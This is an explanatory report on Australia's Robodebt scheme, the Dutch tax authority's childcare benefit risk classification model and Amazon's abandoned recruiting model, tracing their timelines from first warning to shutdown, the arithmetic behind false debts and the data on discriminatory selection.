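# Automated Decision Systems Stopped Only After Years: Robodebt, the Dutch Childcare Benefits Scandal and Amazon's Recruiting Model

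## The three systems and how their delays are measured

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly shapes, decisions about individual people. Some systems follow fixed rules that officials or programmers wrote, while others use a model that derives its rules from past cases. Welfare agencies, tax offices and employers use these systems because software can process far more files than human staff can. When a system goes wrong, its errors occur on the same scale, and the operator (the agency or company that runs the system and can stop it) may take years to shut it down.

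Three cases have become standard examples of failed automated decision systems: Robodebt, an Australian programme for reclaiming welfare payments; the model the Dutch tax authority used to pick benefit claims for checks; and Amazon's experimental program for ranking job applicants. The dates fit the description of harmful systems that ran undetected for years better in some cases than in others. Australian officials had warned that Robodebt's method conflicted with the law before the programme began. Amazon's specialists saw the fault in their program within about a year, and nobody has shown that any applicant was denied a job because of it.

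### What each system decided

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, which decided whether current and former welfare recipients owed the government money. It used income averaging, in which the department divided the yearly income that the tax office had on file for a person evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each. People who had reported less than that while on benefits had to explain the difference or repay. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court ruling on compensation, put the government's unlawfully asserted debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government sent demands to about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

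Beach dated the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019, and the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of the official inquiries, gives the same months. The department changed the programme's form and name during that time, and Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff of the department's successor agency, lists four names. The 2015 version was a manual process that already relied on averaging; the online system went live on 11 July 2016, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Counting only the online years therefore shortens the scheme by about a year.

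The Dutch system belonged to Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, which awards, pays and reclaims childcare benefit. This benefit covers part of what parents spend on formal childcare, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, counted about 583,000 households that receive it. The office's risk classification model scored each new or changed application between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of error, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand before payment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* made the model's use of nationality as a risk factor widely known. The office ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit, according to the state secretary for finance's letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

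The model selected people for checks, and staff then decided on their entitlement without seeing the score or the reason for the selection. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports that between 2014 and 2019 staff checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected, a figure that covers both benefits. A check was dangerous because, under the law as the office then applied it, a parent who had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid could lose the benefit and have to pay it back. The childcare benefits scandal refers to this wider affair, of which the model is only one part. As of April 2022, the ministry had not yet compared the people the model had selected with those who had come forward as victims.

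Almost everything public about Amazon's system comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article based on anonymous accounts from five people who knew the project. Work began in 2014, and a team at the company's Edinburgh engineering hub grew to around a dozen people. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to find the best candidates automatically. Applicants received between one and five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, and the system never became a finished product. The public learned of the matter on 10 October 2018.

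Accounts differ on whether the tool ever affected a real hiring decision. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon did not deny that recruiters had looked at the recommendations, which narrows the disagreement. Dastin identified no applicant who was rejected because of the tool's rankings.

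A false positive is a person the system flags or charges who did nothing wrong. Under a reversed burden of proof, the accused person must disprove the claim, and silence counts as confirmation. For example, a Robodebt recipient who did not answer ended up with a debt. A proxy is a seemingly neutral feature that stands in for a protected one such as sex or ethnicity, as the name of a women's college on a résumé does for sex. Selective labels are data that record the true outcome only for the people the system picked for examination. An office that checks only high-scoring families learns very little about mistakes among everyone else, and its records will tend to suggest that it checked the right families.

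### Six stages and two delays

Between the first damage such a system does and the day it ends lie several events, and short accounts tend to run them together. It helps to keep six apart:

1. First harm: someone loses money, time or a fair chance because of the system's output.
2. First warning: someone puts on record that the system itself is at fault. A complaint about one wrong letter does not qualify, while a memo arguing that the method breaks the law does.
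3. Recognition: a person with the power to stop the system accepts that it is at fault.
4. Decision: that person, or a body such as a cabinet, resolves to end it.
5. Actual stop: the operator ceases to use the system's output on anyone.
6. Repair: the operator cancels wrong decisions, returns money and compensates people.

Detection delay is the time from the first harm to the first recorded warning. Response delay is the time from that warning to the day the system stops, including the time taken to recognize the problem and decide what to do. Better monitoring can shorten the detection delay, but it does little when an operator has already been warned and keeps the system running.

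The stages need not come in this order. If someone warns before launch, the detection delay is zero and the response delay starts before anyone is harmed. Neither delay includes repair, although for the people affected the failure lasts until repair is complete. In June 2026, Beach approved a new Robodebt settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of about A$112 million from 2021. According to projections before the court, the last individual payments will go out by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

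It can also be unclear when a system stopped. In 2017 the Australian department partly suspended averaging while it reworked the programme, then resumed, so this was a pause rather than a stop. The Dutch office last ran its model in late 2019 but kept using the scores from that run until mid-July 2020, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Azarkan and De Vries, 2022), an exchange of written questions and answers between a member of parliament and the state secretary. It used them for purposes beyond the monthly selection, including choosing addresses for joint inspection projects.

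### The dates

Two more sources supply dates for Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) then examined the conduct of six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. The dates for all three systems are these:

| Stage | Robodebt | Dutch risk classification model | Amazon's recruiting model |
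|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | Exact date not known; between April 2015 (pilot), per the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and 1 July 2015 (full start), per the Attorney-General's Department | Not known; April 2013 (first monthly run) at the earliest, per the Tweede Kamer letter of 2021 | Not known; no identified victim in Dastin |
| First recorded warning | 7 November 2014, per the National Anti-Corruption Commission | 2013, month not known, per the Tweede Kamer letter of 2021 | By 2015, per Dastin |
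| Recognition by someone able to stop it | Disputed; early 2017, per Beach, or September 2019, the date of the Solicitor-General's advice, per the National Anti-Corruption Commission | Late 2019 at the earliest, per the Tweede Kamer letter of 2021 | Not known for executives; "the company" by 2015, per Dastin |
| Decision to stop | Exact date not known; after the September 2019 advice, per the National Anti-Corruption Commission | July 2020, per the Tweede Kamer letter of 2021 | Not known |
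| Actual stop | November 2019, per the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme | November 2019 for the monthly runs, mid-July 2020 for the leftover scores, per Azarkan and De Vries | By early 2017, per Dastin |
| Repair | From 2020, per the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme; last payments due by July 2028, per Beach | Under way in November 2021, per the Tweede Kamer letter of that year; end not known | Not known |

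For Robodebt the detection delay is zero, because officials identified the flaw in writing before the scheme began. On 7 November 2014 a policy official in the Department of Social Services advised that the calculation method was flawed because it "does not accord with legislation", and on 18 December a departmental lawyer raised a similar, more cautious doubt. Both warnings came more than six months before full operation. Sources give different dates for the pilot. The Royal Commission dates it to April 2015, the Attorney-General's Department's summary to May to June, and Services Australia only to "early 2015". A committee of the Cabinet did not approve the measure until 25 March, so April is about as early as a pilot could plausibly have begun, but the warnings came before any of these dates. The response delay is five years, and the scheme was operating for roughly four years and four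 months of that time.

The date of recognition is harder to fix, because it depends on what particular people understood. Justice Beach thought that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it was certainly clear by 2017. The Royal Commission held that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The government took well over two years to act if recognition is dated to the beginning of 2017, and about two months on the most generous reading, which dates it to the Solicitor-General's advice.

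The length of the Dutch delays depends on what counts as a warning. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman, whose office handles complaints against the government, questioned the indicator that recorded whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. After hearing the benefits office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could be discriminatory in effect. If this was the first warning, the detection delay was less than a year and the response delay was about six years, or longer if measured until the benefits office gave up the leftover scores.

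The 2013 doubt seems the better date for detection, because it concerned the model's own rules and the data protection authority found in July 2020 that this use of nationality had been discriminatory. However, the doubt was about only one indicator, which the office removed from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. If detection is instead dated to when the office examined the model's output as a whole, which by the state secretary's account did not properly happen until late 2019, the detection delay is more than six years and there is almost no response delay.

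Still, "undetected" fits this case better than it fits the other two. The people the model selected most often were disproportionately single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. The staff who handled their files could not have traced that pattern to the model, because they saw neither the scores nor the reasons for selection.

Amazon's case has no established first harm, so strictly it has no detection delay. The nearest substitute is the time from the start of work to the discovery of the fault, about a year. The response delay ran from 2015 or shortly before to early 2017, between one and a little over two years, during which the company edited the programs to neutralise particular terms and kept the project going. The fault was undisclosed for much longer than it was undetected, since Dastin's article appeared more than a year and a half after the team had gone. Applicants would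 have had little chance of finding out for themselves. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult because candidates might never know that the employer was using it.

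## How Robodebt turned tax records into debts

Robodebt compared two sets of records that covered different lengths of time. Australian employers told the tax office once a year how much they had paid each worker, under a system called Pay-As-You-Go. People on benefits reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight. The law, as quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, based each payment on the income a person "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight. A yearly total does not show when in the year the money came in, so Robodebt used income averaging, which assumed steady pay.

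### From a tax record to a demand for money

Beach and the National Anti-Corruption Commission describe the same sequence:

1. The department took a person's employment income for a whole financial year, July to June, from the tax office's data.
2. It divided that income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
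4. Where the average was higher, it asked the person to explain the difference. According to an internal email of January 2017, people had 21 days to confirm or correct the figures.
5. If the person did not show that the original report was right, the department recalculated the benefit as though the averaged income were real. It then declared the difference a debt.
6. It collected the debt by withholding part of later benefit payments, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts.

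The department did not need evidence at any stage that someone had under-reported their income. It could raise a debt because the person had not responded. The 2015 pilot covered 2,600 recipients, according to the Attorney-General's Department. About 60 per cent of them did not respond to attempts to contact them, a much higher proportion than the budget estimates had assumed.

A person's failure to reply to a letter is weak evidence about their earnings. The debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have had to document wages from five years earlier. The Commission also found that the department's debt process bewildered recipients, and that its designers had not considered the extra difficulties faced by people in rural and remote areas.

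The department hired private debt collectors on commission and required them to warn debtors that not paying could lead to severe measures. A 2016 law removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts and allowed the department, in some circumstances, to stop debtors from leaving the country, according to the Attorney-General's Department. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, then minister for human services, approved a proposal to use these travel bans against people with Robodebt debts.

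### The arithmetic of averaging

Australian unemployment benefits are income-tested. Recipients can earn a small amount each fortnight without losing any benefit, and above that amount they lose part of each extra dollar. The thresholds change over the years, so the example below uses figures close to those that applied in Robodebt's later years to Newstart, then the main unemployment payment. It assumes that the first A$104 earned each fortnight does not reduce the benefit, and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar between A$104 and A$254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above A$254.

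A worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and spend the other half on benefits with no earnings. The worker reports this correctly. The tax office records a yearly income of A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
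| Correct cut in benefit per fortnight | None, no benefit paid | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit if the average were real | None, no benefit paid | A$522.60 |
| False debt | A$0 | 13 × A$522.60 = A$6,793.80 |

The recipient loses A$75 for the A$150 of income between the two thresholds and A$447.60 for the A$746 above the upper threshold, a total of A$522.60. If the benefit was worth at least that much a fortnight, the department would demand A$6,793.80 from someone who owed nothing.

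If r(x) is the amount by which earnings of x reduce a fortnight's benefit, the true overpayment for that fortnight is r(actual) − r(reported). Using the year's average fortnightly earnings instead gives r(average) − r(reported), which is wrong by r(average) − r(actual). The reported figure cancels out, so the error depends only on the person's average and actual earnings, not on whether they reported honestly.

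Averaging produces no error for people with steady earnings. Someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year also averages A$1,000. If that person reported A$1,000, there is no discrepancy. If they reported only A$400, the department overpaid them by A$360 each fortnight, and averaging gives the correct total of A$9,360 over a full year on benefit. The method could therefore find real overpayments, which is part of why it looked reasonable to people who had steady salaries in mind.

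Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose a casual worker is on benefit all year, earns A$600 one fortnight and nothing the next, and reports it all. The correct benefit cut is A$282.60 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Averaging the earnings to A$300 a fortnight would cut the benefit by A$102.60 each time, or A$205.20 in total. Over the whole year, the government would therefore appear to have underpaid this worker. Yet a calculation that counted only the fortnights in which averaged earnings exceeded reported earnings would still produce a debt of A$1,333.80.

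The largest false debts come from wages earned outside the benefit period. If the worker in the table had found a new job after only four fortnights on benefit, the yearly income would be A$44,000 and the fortnightly average about A$1,692, which corresponds to a cut of about A$938 a fortnight. If the benefit was worth less than that, the department would treat all of it as an overpayment, although the worker earned nothing in those weeks.

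### How many recipients had steady earnings

Few recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, analysed government data on people who received five kinds of payment between 2010–11 and 2018–19, and summarised his findings in 2023 on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. Recipients of these payments made up about 91 per cent of the people whose records the department reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Among those with earnings, the share with stable income was under 3 per cent for youth payments, around 5 per cent for Newstart and for Austudy (a student payment), and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments.

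Among people with variable income, more than 90 per cent had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their own average by more than A$100, and more than 80 per cent had differences of more than A$200. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. About 783,000 were receiving Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year roughly 500,000 joined and 325,000 left.

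Whiteford found that parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. One measure, the Working Credit, lets people keep more of their benefit when they pick up some work (the examples above leave it out). Averaging was therefore least reliable for people who took the kind of work that the benefit rules encouraged.

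Students fared badly for a simpler reason, because the tax year starts in July and the academic year starts around January. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court over her debt, told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the financial year and then stopped to study on Austudy. Her debt arose because Robodebt spread those wages across the whole year. Her case matches the one in the table except for the amounts.

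### What officers did before 2015

Before Robodebt, Australian social security agencies had compared benefit records with income data from other agencies for more than 30 years, and had used averaging for about as long. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, they used averaging only when tax records suggested that a person had declared too little and a full investigation had failed to show how much of the year's income belonged to the period on benefit. Experienced compliance officers did this work by hand. They asked employers for details, consulted other sources and talked to the recipient. Averaging sometimes overstated a person's income, but apparently in few cases, and even fewer people complained.

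According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's account, officers used income averaging relatively rarely before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement, and alongside other information that gave them some assurance that the result was reliable. Averaging was legitimate if other evidence showed that the average represented the person's actual income, such as the recipient's confirmation that their pay had been regular throughout the period.

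In both accounts, an officer's inquiry came before the calculation, but they differ over what the inquiry had to achieve. The anti-corruption investigators treated averaging as a last resort when the officer could not find better evidence. The Royal Commission held that the officer had to find some positive reason to believe that the income was steady. The arithmetic supports the Royal Commission's view, because an average is right for steady earners, and failing to find someone's payslips does not show that their earnings were steady. If an officer had tried every source and found nothing, averaging might still have been the least bad estimate available, but that would justify using it only cautiously and in few cases.

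The department went on calling averaging a "last resort" after 2015, but by then it used the phrase for cases where the person had not supplied the details in time, rather than for the end of an investigation.

### What automation changed

The idea came from the department's Customer Compliance branch in early 2014, when staff there had far more discrepancies than they could investigate. According to an internal email of November 2014, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, 260,000 people had mismatched income for 2013–14, and staff could complete about 30,000 reviews that year. Another analysis found 866,857 mismatches from the three preceding financial years that nobody had begun to examine.

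Checking with employers was the slow part of the process. In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, commented on a paper that proposed fewer of these checks. Its premise, he wrote, was "why do we need to seek additional verification" when the data came from a trusted third party. The tax data gave a reliable yearly total, but the department needed a fortnightly figure, which the data did not contain.

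By November the proposal was to calculate debts automatically from tax office information, without verification from employers. The department planned to keep the old method for the highest-risk cases and use the new one for everybody else, so lower-risk people would have their cases checked less carefully.

The Royal Commission found that the manual programme had already dramatically increased the use of averaging before the online system opened, so software did not cause all of the harm that followed. The decisive change was that officers stopped searching for evidence. Without that step, computers could send letters and calculate debts faster than any team of investigators could have.

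The Royal Commission named automation, and the removal of the human element, as a key factor in the harm. That is fair if the human element means an inquiry into the person's circumstances, because an official's involvement alone was not enough. In 2017 Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, introduced a manual step before the calculation of any averaged debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department, between about 52 and 66 per cent of debts in the three financial years from 2017–18 still involved averaging. The officer at the end of the process lacked the evidence that investigators had previously collected.

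By the end of December 2016 the press was attacking the scheme heavily, and the department defended it by saying that nothing essential was new. In early January 2017 Karen Harfield, a senior manager, sent colleagues an explanation that specialist staff had drafted. According to the explanation, averaging had been around since at least 1981 and the method for calculating a debt had not changed. But it also stated that customers now had to provide the correct information, which the department had previously got from the employer. The defence was accurate about the formula but misleading about the programme, because checks on whether the formula suited a particular person had made the older practice tolerable.

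### How many debts were wrong

By Beach's totals, the government claimed an average of roughly A$4,070 from each of about 433,000 people and took an average of about A$1,970 from each person who paid. Nearly nine in ten of those with a debt paid at least part of it. News reports often give a larger number of victims. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that more than half a million Australians were affected, but a person could be affected by the policy without having a debt.

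These totals count debts that had no proper legal basis, but some of the recipients had probably been overpaid, and an officer with their payslips might have shown it. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. This did not establish how much each person owed, so the share of false positives among the 433,000 remains uncertain.

The most direct test of accuracy dates from 2014, before the scheme began. The department compared debts calculated by income averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department. That figure counts any difference, small or large, in either direction, so it does not show how many people owed nothing.

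In another exercise, in November 2014, a project officer applied averaging to tax records for 2010–11. Of the cases, 94 per cent came out as overpayments and 6 per cent showed no debt. The exercise measured how often the formula produced a debt, not how many people under review owed money. The worker in the table above would have been among the 94 per cent.

In the version of the scheme that began in February 2017, about 48 per cent of the people who received an initial letter had to account for a discrepancy but did not end up with a debt. It is unclear from this figure how many of the rest owed money, because a person could end up with a debt simply by failing to reply.

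### What the debts did to people

People on benefits have little money to spare, and many had only weeks to pay. RNZ reported that some took out loans, sold their cars or used up savings. The Royal Commission found that others ran down their retirement funds or used credit cards, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Later refunds did not undo the harm to people who, for example, had to manage without a car after selling theirs to pay.

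Being accused harmed people even when they owed nothing. The Royal Commission found that ministers did not distinguish fraud from the accidental overpayments that are bound to happen when people with irregular wages must report them every fortnight. Recipients described feeling vilified and worn down. The inquiry said people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", a description that also fits those who successfully explained the discrepancy.

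The department tried to treat vulnerable people differently by letting staff place a marker, called a vulnerability indicator, on their files. People with a marker might get help from an officer instead of the standard online review. The Royal Commission judged this hopelessly inadequate. The department had decided that the markers for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring responsibilities did not count for these reviews. For at least part of the scheme, it also offered help only to people with a current marker, even if their files showed earlier ones. In September 2015 the department learned that one man, who later died, had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. The inquiry found that his file should have carried a marker but did not.

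Frontline workers also suffered. Some told the inquiry they felt unprepared for callers in severe distress. One former employee described hearing several suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission on their sons' behalf. The inquiry knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a letter about an income discrepancy in 2017, and it was confident there had been others. Services Australia, the department's successor, could not say how many people had died, and the commissioner accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could gather such figures reliably. Three years later, Beach wrote of many documented cases of deaths connected to the assertion of a Robodebt. The settlement he approved provided for people who had developed a recognised psychiatric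 illness after such a death.

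## How the Dutch model picked families for checks, and how checks became debts

Robodebt's software calculated what people supposedly owed, but the Dutch risk classification model only picked families for officials to check. The Dutch debts came from how officials then applied the benefit rules.

Parents received childcare benefit in advance, based on what they told the benefits office about their expected hours of care, the hourly cost and their expected income. After the year ended, the office set the final amount using their tax assessment. Every family also had to pay its own contribution. The law made parents responsible for correct information and complete records. The office used the model only at the advance stage.

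### How the model scored applications

Staff of the benefits office built the model in 2013, according to the state secretary's November 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer. They gave the software a list of possible indicators and thousands of applications that officials had checked by hand and marked as correct or incorrect. The software measured how well each indicator separated the two groups. If a value of an indicator was common among incorrect applications and rare among correct ones, it raised the score of any new application that had it. The reverse pattern lowered the score. Staff left out indicators that predicted nothing.

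The software also looked for cut-off points. The state secretary gave the example that errors might be more common when a family lived more than ten kilometres from the childcare. A small parental contribution was often one of the stronger signs of error. An official list of the model's indicators, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, covers 2014 to 2019. The office used the number of people registered at the applicant's address in all six years, the applicant's outstanding debts in five, the distance to the childcare in four and the number of house moves in three.

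The model combined indicators. Two people registered at one address could be a single parent with a child or two adults without children, so the model used that number together with the number of children living there. According to a second letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), these connections made it impossible to say how much any one indicator had added to a score over time. The ministry also acknowledged that the model relied on correlations, and that nobody had established beforehand whether an indicator was related to the cause of errors.

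Some of the model's first training examples came from the forerunner of a register in which the tax authority recorded suspicions of fraud. Staff later added the results of checks that the model had prompted, along with some applications chosen at random. The model therefore predicted whether an official would find fault with an application. Under the strict rules of the time, a missing document could count as a fault, so a fault did not mean that the parent had tried to cheat. According to the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded in 2024 that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud when it used the model.

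The monthly scores averaged 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. The office selected as many of the highest-scoring applications as its staff could handle, with no fixed cut-off, so the same score could lead to a check one month and not the next. An automatic filter removed applications in which nothing had changed, those from people with a pending objection and those that staff had recently checked.

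Officials saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so a high score could not prejudice them. But they also could not tell parents why the office had picked their file, or judge whether the reason was good. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was wrong with their information, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer.

Officials tested the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. New applicants had to wait for their first payment, usually for a month and sometimes for several. Existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. The state secretary acknowledged that the delay could put people in financial difficulty, and that the office wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or when staff did not record them properly.

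### Citizenship and its stand-ins

The state secretary gave two reasons for including the indicator for Dutch nationality. The first was that staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the application and made more mistakes. The second was the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013, in which criminal gangs allegedly arranged for people to register as Dutch residents and claim benefits. Those claims were for healthcare and housing, according to a DutchNews.nl article on the parliamentary inquiry, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The office nevertheless put the indicator into the childcare model too.

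The citizenship indicator was "yes" for anyone with Dutch nationality, including people who also held another. A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. The state secretary noted in the Tweede Kamer letter of April 2022 that a "no" could never lead to selection by itself. Selected people differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, and most would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if a single indicator had been different. Citizenship therefore looks less decisive, but removing the indicator also could not be expected to change much.

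The office removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Over the years, the training examples had come to include more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality.

Another indicator was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, the personal number that the Dutch government gives every resident. According to the office's own privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. An adult with a recently issued number has usually immigrated, so the indicator was a proxy for foreign origin, whatever the person's nationality. The state secretary drew parliament's attention to this only in April 2022.

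In November 2019 the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, when the childcare model no longer used citizenship. People without Dutch nationality were still over-represented, as were people in cities, people without a partner, families with an income below €20,000, and families with several children in care, many hours of care or a long way to travel to it. The state secretary attributed part of the pattern to demography, because parents on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

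### Whom the office checked most

In October 2021, Amnesty International published an analysis of the model based on official documents. It concluded that using citizenship as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, and that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. It also objected that nobody could account for a selection, because the model changed its own weights and officials could not see how it worked. Amnesty did not have records of individual applications, so it could not measure how much more often the office had picked people of foreign origin.

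The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) did that a year later, in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (2022). It obtained data on everyone who had received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036). It counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside the Dutch one, or if they had immigrated after 1 January 1989. The researchers then compared how often each group had faced four kinds of check:

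- selection by the risk classification model;
- a rule, called High Benefit, High Risk, that picked out awards above a certain yearly amount;
- group investigations of the clients of a suspect childcare provider;
- checks made when the office fixed the final amount after the year had ended.

In 2014 the model selected 2.69 per cent of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33 per cent of those of Dutch origin. The odds of selection are the chance of being selected divided by the chance of not being selected, so they were 2.69 to 97.31 for the first group and 0.33 to 99.67 for the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8.3, and the institute calculated 8.39 from unrounded data. Because selection was rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages.

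| Type of check | 2014, Dutch origin | 2014, foreign origin | Odds ratio 2014 | 2018, Dutch origin | 2018, foreign origin | Odds ratio 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 0.16% | 0.91% | 5.74 |
| High-amount rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 0.61% | 2.13% | 3.52 |
| Group investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | None | None | None |
| Final-amount checks | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.72 | 17.82% | 21.17% | 1.24 |
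| All four together | 11.03% | 21.38% | 2.19 | 18.33% | 23.02% | 1.33 |

The institute did not publish odds ratios for the final-amount checks, and the two in the table follow from its percentages.

The high-amount rule used only the size of the award, not nationality, but it still produced an odds ratio of 5.60 in 2014, probably because low income is linked to high benefits. The widest gap came from the group investigations, in which people chose the targets.

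Selection rates for people with dual nationality provide a test of the proxies in the model. In 2014 the model selected 1.43 per cent of them, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch origin. Both groups scored "yes" on the citizenship indicator, so the gap must have come from other indicators.

The institute checked whether the number of children, the applicant's sex or the type of childcare could explain the differences, but the gaps remained. It did not control for income, which was an indicator in the model and determined the size of the benefit. The checks fell much more heavily on people of foreign origin, but the figures do not show how much of this was due to income, and the institute did not investigate causes.

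It did not need to for the legal question. Under Dutch equal treatment law, a large difference in effect is enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice hits one group particularly hard. The institute classed this as discrimination on the ground of race, whereas the data protection authority had found discrimination by nationality only. The institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, explained in NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* that parents who complained would not have to provide further proof. The tax authority would have to show in each case that it had not discriminated.

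### How a small fault became a large debt

Until October 2019, an official could treat a whole application as unjustified because of a missing piece of information or a small unpaid part of the parent's contribution, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament. Amnesty International gives a missing signature on the childcare contract as another example. The office could instead have recalculated the benefit and reclaimed only the excess, for example when a parent had claimed too many hours.

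The office decided that a single fault cancelled a family's entitlement to the entire benefit. It then reclaimed the full amount, because it read an article of the general benefits act as requiring it to recover any overpayment in full. The highest administrative court accepted this practice until October 2019.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000 in a year and receives a benefit of €10,000. The parents should pay the other €2,000 themselves, but they can prove only €11,500 of the costs.

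| | Proportionate recovery | All-or-nothing recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the office accepts | €11,500 | None |
| Benefit the family may keep | €9,583 | €0 |
| Debt | €417 | €10,000 |

The benefit covered ten-twelfths of the costs, so a proportionate correction would take back ten-twelfths of the unproven €500, or about €417. Under all-or-nothing recovery, the debt is €10,000, 24 times as much. If C is the total cost, u the unproven costs and B the benefit, the proportionate debt is B × u/C and the all-or-nothing debt is B. The second is C/u times the first, so the debt becomes more disproportionate as the unproven share of the costs gets smaller.

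The debt also grew with the benefit, which was highest for families with the lowest incomes. A better-off family with the same costs and the same missing €500 but a €4,000 benefit would have had to repay €4,000. The model therefore tended to select the families who would lose the most from a strict decision. A family that made the same mistake three years in a row could owe three years' benefit.

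Few checks of applications selected by the model seem to have ended in the loss of the whole benefit. The benefits office's study put the average recovery in childcare cases at 45 per cent, which suggests that many officials made partial corrections. The checks took place at the advance stage, when the office had often paid out only part of the year's benefit.

A large debt could also bring an accusation of fraud. The office had a label for people who had received too much through intent or gross negligence, and the law required it to prove this in each case. But from at least 2012 to 2019, the tax authority automatically gave the label to anyone whose debt exceeded a certain amount. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received it. According to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, a later sample suggested that the label was unjustified in about 94 per cent of cases. The family in the example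 would be unlikely to reach such a threshold with a debt of €417, but might well do so with €10,000. The tax authority then treated the size of the debt, which came from the all-or-nothing rule, as evidence of bad intent.

People with the label could not get a repayment plan that took account of their income, only the standard plan of 24 equal monthly instalments. For a debt of €10,000 that is €417 a month, so the family would pay every month what it should have owed in total. If people could not keep up, the tax authority could take money from their wages or bank accounts and seize their belongings. In some cases it also refused to join a settlement of a person's debts with all creditors. The ministry acknowledged that people could fall below the subsistence level as a result.

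Two other practices made it harder for families to escape the checks and debts. In some procedures, the office stopped the benefit on the day it sent a reminder asking for documents, although the law required it to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed. The tax authority also kept a register of fraud signals, which contained nearly 250,000 people. Staff put about half of them on a supervision list, and the office then sent every new application or change from those people to an official, whose check could lead to another strict decision.

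Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. DutchNews.nl reported that social workers had taken more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, although this figure does not show how many were taken because of the debts. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it an incentive to reclaim as much as possible whether or not the accusations were right.

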